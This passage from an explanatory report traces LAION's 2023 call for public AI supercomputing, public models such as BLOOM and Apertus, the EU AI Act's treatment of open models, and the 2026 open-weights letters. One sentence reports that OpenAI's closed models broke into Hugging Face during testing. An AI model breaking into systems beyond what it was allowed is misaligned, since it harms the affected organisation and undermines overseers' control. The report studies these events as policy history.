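LAION had a good precedent for its claim that scientists could train large open models on a public computer. In 2022 the BigScience project, with more than a thousand participants, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. The team trained it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, using 384 A100s for about three and a half months. BLOOM covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Huu Nguyen, who later co-wrote the petition, helped assemble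 its training data, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, organised the project.

BLOOM showed that a loose group of volunteers and academics could finish such a training run, but the model did worse than GPT-3 in Stanford University's broad comparison of language models, which used mostly English tasks. BigScience published it under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, so by stricter definitions it is not open source.

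The best recent example of a language model trained on a public supercomputer is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them non-English, from more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 GH200 chips on the Alps supercomputer.

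Apertus comes closer than any other large model to what LAION meant by open. Its developers published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to rebuild the training data. They also left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the owners opted out after the text was collected. The petition had avoided this subject. Apertus did not match the best closed models of 2025, but in its developers' own tests it did about as well as leading open-weight models on multilingual tasks, and better than most other fully open models.

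EuroLLM-9B is a multilingual model that a group of European universities and companies trained on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) gives a rough idea of how far such models are from its estimate for GPT-4.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
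| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | About 350 billion | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2024 | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1% |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% |

More than two years after GPT-4, the largest of these public projects used about a third as much computation as GPT-4 had. Hardware alone no longer explains this gap, since JUPITER could repeat the whole Apertus run in about nine days at 35% utilisation. That would still require giving one team the entire machine for that time and paying enough experienced engineers to use it well. LAION asked for 100,000 chips and said much less about salaries, although the companies it wanted to catch up with were spending heavily on both.

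OpenEuroLLM, the EU's main project of this kind, began in February 2025. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres are developing open models for all the EU's official languages, with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays about €20 million. This is less than 1% of the cost of one gigafactory. In 2025 the partners and another European project released small reference models for 38 languages so that researchers could compare results across languages on equal terms. The partners planned their first full models for mid-2026 and the final ones for 2028.

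LAION's Jitsev works on OpenEuroLLM through the Jülich centre, one of the partners, and the consortium named LAION among the open-science groups it would cooperate with. LAION members have also used public machines for smaller projects. In 2023 LAION and hessian.AI, the centre co-directed by Kristian Kersting, adapted Meta's Llama 2 to German on a computer in Hesse. Nguyen helped lead Aurora-M, a multilingual model with 15 billion parameters that volunteers trained on Finland's LUMI and released in 2024.

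LAION got some of the research it wanted, but on a much smaller scale and as a participant in other people's programmes. These projects also support part of its argument. Outsiders can examine Apertus's data and training in a way they cannot with GPT-4 or most open-weight models, and a public institution has shown it is willing to allow this.

### Whether the petition had any influence

No known official text cites LAION's petition. The most promising candidate, paper 20/6231 of the Bundestag, the German parliament, predates it. In this paper, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, the German federal government answers questions from the right-wing party AfD about LEAM, the German AI Association's plan for a computing centre. The economics ministry sent the answer on 24 March 2023, and the Bundestag published it on 28 March, the day before LAION opened its petition.

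The answer records what the government thought just before the petition. The government found the association's earlier figure of about €300 million for a dedicated AI centre plausible, but did not agree that a lack of computing power was an acute threat to Germany's digital sovereignty. It was still examining whether and how to support LEAM, and was considering using existing or planned computing centres. That is roughly what happened, since JUPITER and the Stuttgart AI Factory both belong to established centres. EuroHPC had already chosen Jülich as JUPITER's host in June 2022.

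The Centre for Future Generations' introduction describes a growing number of people who want a large public institution for AI, and names von der Leyen among them. It does not trace the idea to LAION either. Von der Leyen came to RAISE through the Commission's chief scientific advisers, who recommended a European institute for AI in science in April 2024. CLAIRE's similar idea was nearly six years old by then.

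The other big programmes also had earlier origins, since the American task force and the British review had both published their plans before 29 March 2023. The one clear change of course after the petition was the EU's decision to open its supercomputers to AI start-ups, which von der Leyen announced in September 2023 and which led to the AI Factories. LAION had asked for almost exactly this, so the petition may have influenced the decision. But business groups had been asking for it too, and ChatGPT's success had drawn governments' attention to Europe's dependence on American companies.

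Industrial competition explains most of the result. The gigafactories' stated purpose is sovereignty and competitiveness. Von der Leyen told the European Parliament in 2025 that a European AI was "essential for our future independence". *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum, a lobby that represents over 3,000 AI companies, supports the sites as infrastructure for "industrial sovereignty". Politicians had reason to listen to such arguments without LAION's petition.

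The programmes' features also suggest that LAION did not shape them, since they lack its more unusual proposals: trans-Atlantic membership, a duty to publish models and graded safety laboratories. Governments mainly provided more chips and easier access for small companies, which industry groups also wanted. One such group, LEAM, had asked for both before LAION did.

The petition and the Commission probably both used the figure of 100,000 chips by coincidence, because it is a round number. By the autumn of 2024, the newest private clusters were that size, and the Centre for Future Generations cited Elon Musk's in its plan. The figure is also four times the 25,000 chips of the largest AI Factories, and the Commission defined the gigafactories partly as multiples of those factories.

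Public pressure seems to have mattered little. In December 2025 a group called AI Movement opened a petition on openPetition, *AI That Works for You* (2025), asking for massive public investment and a CERN for AI. Less than five months later it had 187 signatures out of a target of 500,000. Governments spent billions on AI computing in these years without any sign that voters were demanding it.

LAION may have had some influence that was never cited. Jitsev and Cherti work at the centre that runs JUPITER, and officials who design public computing programmes talk to the people who use the machines. LAION can fairly be called an early and unusually clear advocate of public computing for AI, which several governments were already moving towards. There is no good evidence that any of them would have acted differently without it.

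### The petition's demands against the results

The verdicts are as of the end of November 2026 and are based only on what existed then. Announced machines could change the verdict in the first row within a few years.

| Demand | What governments did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A facility with at least 100,000 accelerators | JUPITER has 23,536; the EU has chosen no gigafactory sites; the United States has announced Solstice | Unmet |
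| Public funding | Governments paid for the EuroHPC and British machines; private investors are to provide most of the gigafactory money | Partly met |
| Joint project of the EU, US, UK, Canada and Australia | EuroHPC has 38 participating states, but not the United States or Australia | Partly met |
| Open-source models to rival GPT-4 | Apertus is open, with about a third of GPT-4's training computation | Partly met |
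| Open training data | The developers of Apertus published the means to rebuild its data; public computing programmes do not generally require this | Partly met |
| Access for researchers | Thousands of projects have received time, mostly too little to train a large model | Partly met |
| Access for small companies | EuroHPC gives them priority and free support | Met |
| Oversight by democratically elected institutions | Governments sit on EuroHPC's board; the European Parliament has only a limited role | Partly met |
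| Safety laboratories with graded security | State institutes test models, but have no such laboratories | Unmet |

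## Open models in law and in later open letters

From April 2023, LAION and its allies lobbied on the EU's AI Act, which would set obligations for developers of open models. The Act partly exempts open models, but not those trained with more than about half the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. The open rival to GPT-4 that LAION most wanted would probably not qualify.

### LAION's letter of April 2023

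The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act set rules for AI systems according to their use, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses. Legislators later added rules for "general-purpose AI", which has no single use. Schuhmann told Hahn that this category came from Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who had spoken at a parliamentary hearing in March 2022 and wanted general-purpose AI classed as high-risk. If Schuhmann was right, LAION was again arguing with the people behind the pause letter.

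LAION sent its open letter to about nine members of the European Parliament on 28 April 2023. LAION gave three reasons to protect open-source AI:

- **Safety:** researchers and authorities can audit a model and find its risks when they have its data, code and weights.
- **Competition:** small and medium-sized firms can build on open models and avoid depending on a few large companies.
- **Security:** firms and public bodies can adapt a model without handing sensitive data to its developer.

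The third reason is the easiest to defend because it holds even if nobody inspects the model for flaws. LAION also warned that Europe might pass a "point-of-no-return" and become a mere consumer of foreign AI.

LAION asked Parliament to exempt open-source models, "where appropriate", from rules meant for closed models that companies offer as a service. It also wanted duties proportional to each model's actual risk, and it wanted the EU to build large supercomputing facilities for research. The first two requests can conflict, since a very capable open model may be riskier than a weak closed one, and LAION did not say which should take priority.

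The letter had more institutional support than the petition. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, backed it, as did the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies and had started the LEAM plan. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Irina Rish, Kristian Kersting, Robin Rombach and LAION's Jenia Jitsev supported both texts, though the letter lists Jitsev by his job at Jülich. Holger Hoos, who had signed the pause letter, also supported this one. The two positions are compatible, because LAION said it welcomed oversight of AI and objected only to rules that open projects could not meet.

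The supporters disagreed about what the public facilities should look like. Bernhard Schölkopf, who chaired ELLIS, told Hahn that EU countries were unlikely to agree quickly on one site. He wanted several clusters the size of Leonardo, the EU supercomputer in Italy, so that a single project could not occupy the only machine for months. Jitsev still thought a rival to GPT-4 needed one large machine.

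Schuhmann also gave a new estimate of around €2 billion for a machine with 25,000 GPUs. At that rate, the 100,000 GPUs he wanted would cost about €8 billion, well above the $1 billion to $5 billion he gave Sifted at about the same time.

### The joint paper and LAION's second letter

The version of the Act that Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not give LAION what it had asked for. It exempted open-source AI components in general, but not foundation models. Open Future (2023) said these rules prompted it to publish a position paper with five other organisations on 26 July.

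That paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, also carried the names of GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Creative Commons. It is the most useful of the open-source texts from 2023, because its signatories went through Parliament's Article 28b and explained which duties a volunteer project could not carry out:

- A quality management system needs dedicated staff with legal knowledge, and it assumes a finished product.
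- Outside auditors cost money, although anyone can already examine an open model.
- Only the owner of a computing cluster can log its energy use, and open projects usually borrow their clusters.
- Somebody has to keep the documentation for ten years, and EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group without any legal existence.

The signatories proposed basic duties for every foundation model on the market, including open ones, covering transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that developers sold commercially or that passed a threshold, which a new AI Office would set and review. They also wanted the Act to state that publishing components in a public repository did not by itself bring a developer under the law, so a group that only shared its work might still have had no duties.

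LAION took a harder line in its second letter, of 21 September, which asked legislators to regulate applications of AI and leave the "foundational technology" alone. This is hard to reconcile with the July paper, which LAION had signed and which accepted duties for the models themselves. LAION also wanted rewards for companies that publish a base model while keeping the rights to their fine-tuned versions. The ELLIS board supported the letter, and so did Yann LeCun, who had made the same distinction between research and products in April. LAION's summary does not mention public computing.

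### What the final Act requires of open models

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose models. Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider, meaning the organisation that puts a model on the market. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from two of these duties, and Article 54(6) adds a third exemption. None of these exemptions applies to models with "systemic risk".

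| Duty | Article | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators, on request | 53(1)(a) | Excused | Owed |
| Information for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Excused | Owed |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Owed | Owed |
| A public summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | Owed | Owed |
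| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | 54 | Excused | Owed |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 55 | Does not apply | Owed |

To qualify, a provider must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It does not have to publish its training data or training code, though LAION's April 2023 definition of open source included both.

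This makes the exemption less helpful to scrutiny than it looks. Open providers no longer owe regulators the documentation that would have described their training data. The public summary fills part of the gap. According to recital 104, the Act still requires it because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on or whether the developer respected copyright. But a summary reveals far less than the dataset itself, and an outsider was able to find the illegal images in LAION-5B because the dataset was available.

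Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Article 51(2)). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception (Article 52). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, or change the threshold.

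Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about twice the threshold. The Swiss model Apertus, at roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below it. A machine with 100,000 A100s at 35% utilisation would reach the threshold in about 11 days, so LAION's laboratory would have had to meet the full set of duties for any serious rival to GPT-4.

The exemption ends there because openness does nothing to reduce some of the risks that concerned legislators. Recital 110 lists the way a developer releases a model, and the possibility of removing its guardrails, among the things that affect systemic risk. According to Recital 112, the Commission needs early notice of open models in particular because the measures the law requires may be harder to take after release. Seger and colleagues raised the same objection about irreversibility in 2023. It seems a good reason for the rule, but it also points to a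 problem with Article 55, which requires providers to track serious incidents and reduce risks even though they cannot correct downloaded weights or see how people use them. Most of the protection therefore has to come from testing before release.

The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2025. A licence does not count as open-source if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, or restricts companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences, which require the largest companies to ask for separate permission, would probably not qualify. The guidelines also treat somebody who alters a model as a new provider, but generally only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the people most likely to make an open model dangerous would normally have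 no duties under these rules. Other laws would still apply to anything criminal they did with it.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Neither change concerns the exemption for open models.

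### How much the letters achieved

| Request | Made by | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt open models from rules meant for closed services | LAION, April 2023 | Partly, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) |
| Make duties proportional to risk | LAION, April 2023 | Yes, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Build public supercomputers | LAION, April 2023 | Not part of the Act |
| Basic duties for all, heavier ones above a threshold | Joint paper, July 2023 | Mostly |
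| Allow limited real-world testing as research | Joint paper, July 2023 | No, Article 2(8) excludes it |
| Regulate applications and not the technology | LAION, September 2023 | No, Articles 53 to 55 cover the models |

The joint paper came closest to the final law. Legislators were more lenient than its signatories had asked in one respect, exempting open models from technical documentation, which the signatories had been willing to accept as a basic duty.

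This does not prove that the paper caused the outcome. Hahn reported in the spring of 2023 that Brussels was probably already reconsidering the rules for general-purpose AI. Parliament then left foundation models out of its open-source exemption despite LAION's first letter, which is fairly good evidence that the letter did not persuade its immediate audience. The exemption for general-purpose models came from later negotiations with national governments. France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules in November 2023, and they had their own companies to protect, including the French developer Mistral. Although the governments had the votes, the open-source groups probably deserve some credit for giving negotiators workable language.

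### Mozilla's statement

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* at the end of October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. The statement eventually had 1,821 signatures. LeCun, Andrew Ng, Rish, Jitsev and Huu Nguyen signed, as did France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

The signatories admitted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. They acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should release open models, so signing did not mean that they all favoured publishing the weights of the strongest ones. They called for investment in open approaches but did not ask governments for money or a public facility.

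### The 2026 letter for open weights

The argument returned in July 2026, this time in Washington and with much richer supporters. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers, and there were reports of a possible ban on their models. On 24 July, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang used his first post on X to oppose such a ban and share an open letter, Fortune (2026) reported.

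Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes three claims about safety. First, defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Second, closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Third, many researchers examining open models can find weaknesses and build safeguards. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they do not think this justifies a ban.

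They offered no data for these claims, although by then there was considerable evidence on open-weight risk, some of it unfavourable. The second claim did have a recent example, since OpenAI's closed models had broken into Hugging Face, one of the signatories, that month. But the break-in mainly supports closer supervision of testing inside the laboratories, and publishing the models would not have prevented it.

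Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter in favour of open weights at first, but did so over the following weekend. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies had signed by 2 August. They included Meta, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. LAION does not appear in Microsoft's list of signatories. Its 2023 petition had warned of a monopoly of "Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google", all of which signed the letter.

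The companies' reasons for signing were partly commercial. Open models spread demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a few large laboratories, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run them. Signing also committed the companies to very little, since a company can oppose a ban on open weights while keeping its own best models closed, as OpenAI does. LAION, by contrast, had wanted a public institution with a duty to publish.

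### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

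Amodei disputed two of the letter's safety claims. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, particularly in biology, where a defence could take years even in the best case. The signatories had written mostly about cybersecurity, so the two sides were partly discussing different dangers.

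Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Developers of weaker models, such as start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic has an obvious interest in stopping rivals from distilling its models. The testing proposal is easier to support, because it would also bind Anthropic and would rely on evidence to settle whether open models are more dangerous. It also resembles the EU's rule, which drops the open-source exemption once a model is powerful enough. Amodei accepted that the tests would work only if they were global and China took part.

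### "Pacing the Frontier"

A day after Amodei's reply, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

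They were worried about companies automating AI research itself, so that each generation of systems helps build the next faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing such work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option of one.

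The pause letter's signatories had asked for a verifiable pause of at least six months, starting immediately. The employees who signed in 2026 accepted one of LAION's objections to that letter, that a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to those that carry on. LAION had concluded that slowing down was futile, whereas the employees concluded that governments should build the means to slow down together. Saying so in 2023 would almost certainly have embarrassed their employers.

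By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed their employees' statement, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

This has blurred the division of 2023, when LAION called for openness and speed and the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. OpenAI now supports both open weights and a mechanism for slowing AI research. The two positions are compatible as long as the mechanism applies only to the most advanced research. They would conflict if open models caught up, because anyone can continue training a model from its published weights, and governments could not enforce a slowdown without restricting how people use those weights.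 The signatories of the open-weights letter might well call that a premature restriction.

### Public money in the newer letters

Government support remains part of the case for openness, but the requests are smaller. The American signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They did not ask governments to own a supercomputer, join an international project or train a model.

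European groups have kept more of LAION's programme. In November 2025, the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025) asked the leaders of France, Germany and the European Commission to fund an open-source AI "stack" and to reserve part of the EU's public computing, such as the AI Factories, for open-source and public-interest work. LAION, the German AI Association, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Open Future signed it. The request is more realistic than the 2023 petition because the machines already exist or are on order. It would also correct a weakness of the EU's programmes, which generally do not require users to publish anything.

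### Washington's response

The American government has sided with supporters of open weights. In August 2026 it was preparing a framework for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the voluntary reviews would not cover open models. Reuters later reported that the administration had told developers this.

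The EU's rule is nearly the reverse, since an open model there gets the full set of duties once it is powerful enough. The American exemption may do little harm while open models lag behind the best closed ones, but developers of open models, unlike those of closed ones, cannot withdraw a model after a mistake. According to Nolan, the administration had also just made Anthropic suspend two closed models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another.

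Its support for open models has been mostly verbal. Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) noted that open weights were not among the 15 technologies the White House considered critical to national security that month. In early September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which is hostile to the bill, reports that the bill would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about models from "foreign adversary" countries. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the same two aims. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take office in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

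On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The administration was also considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, wanted the administration to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also asked it to give American developers of open models more access to computing.

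That last request is the closest thing in Washington to LAION's, though the two chairs justified it by competition with China. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so both men will lose their chairs in January.
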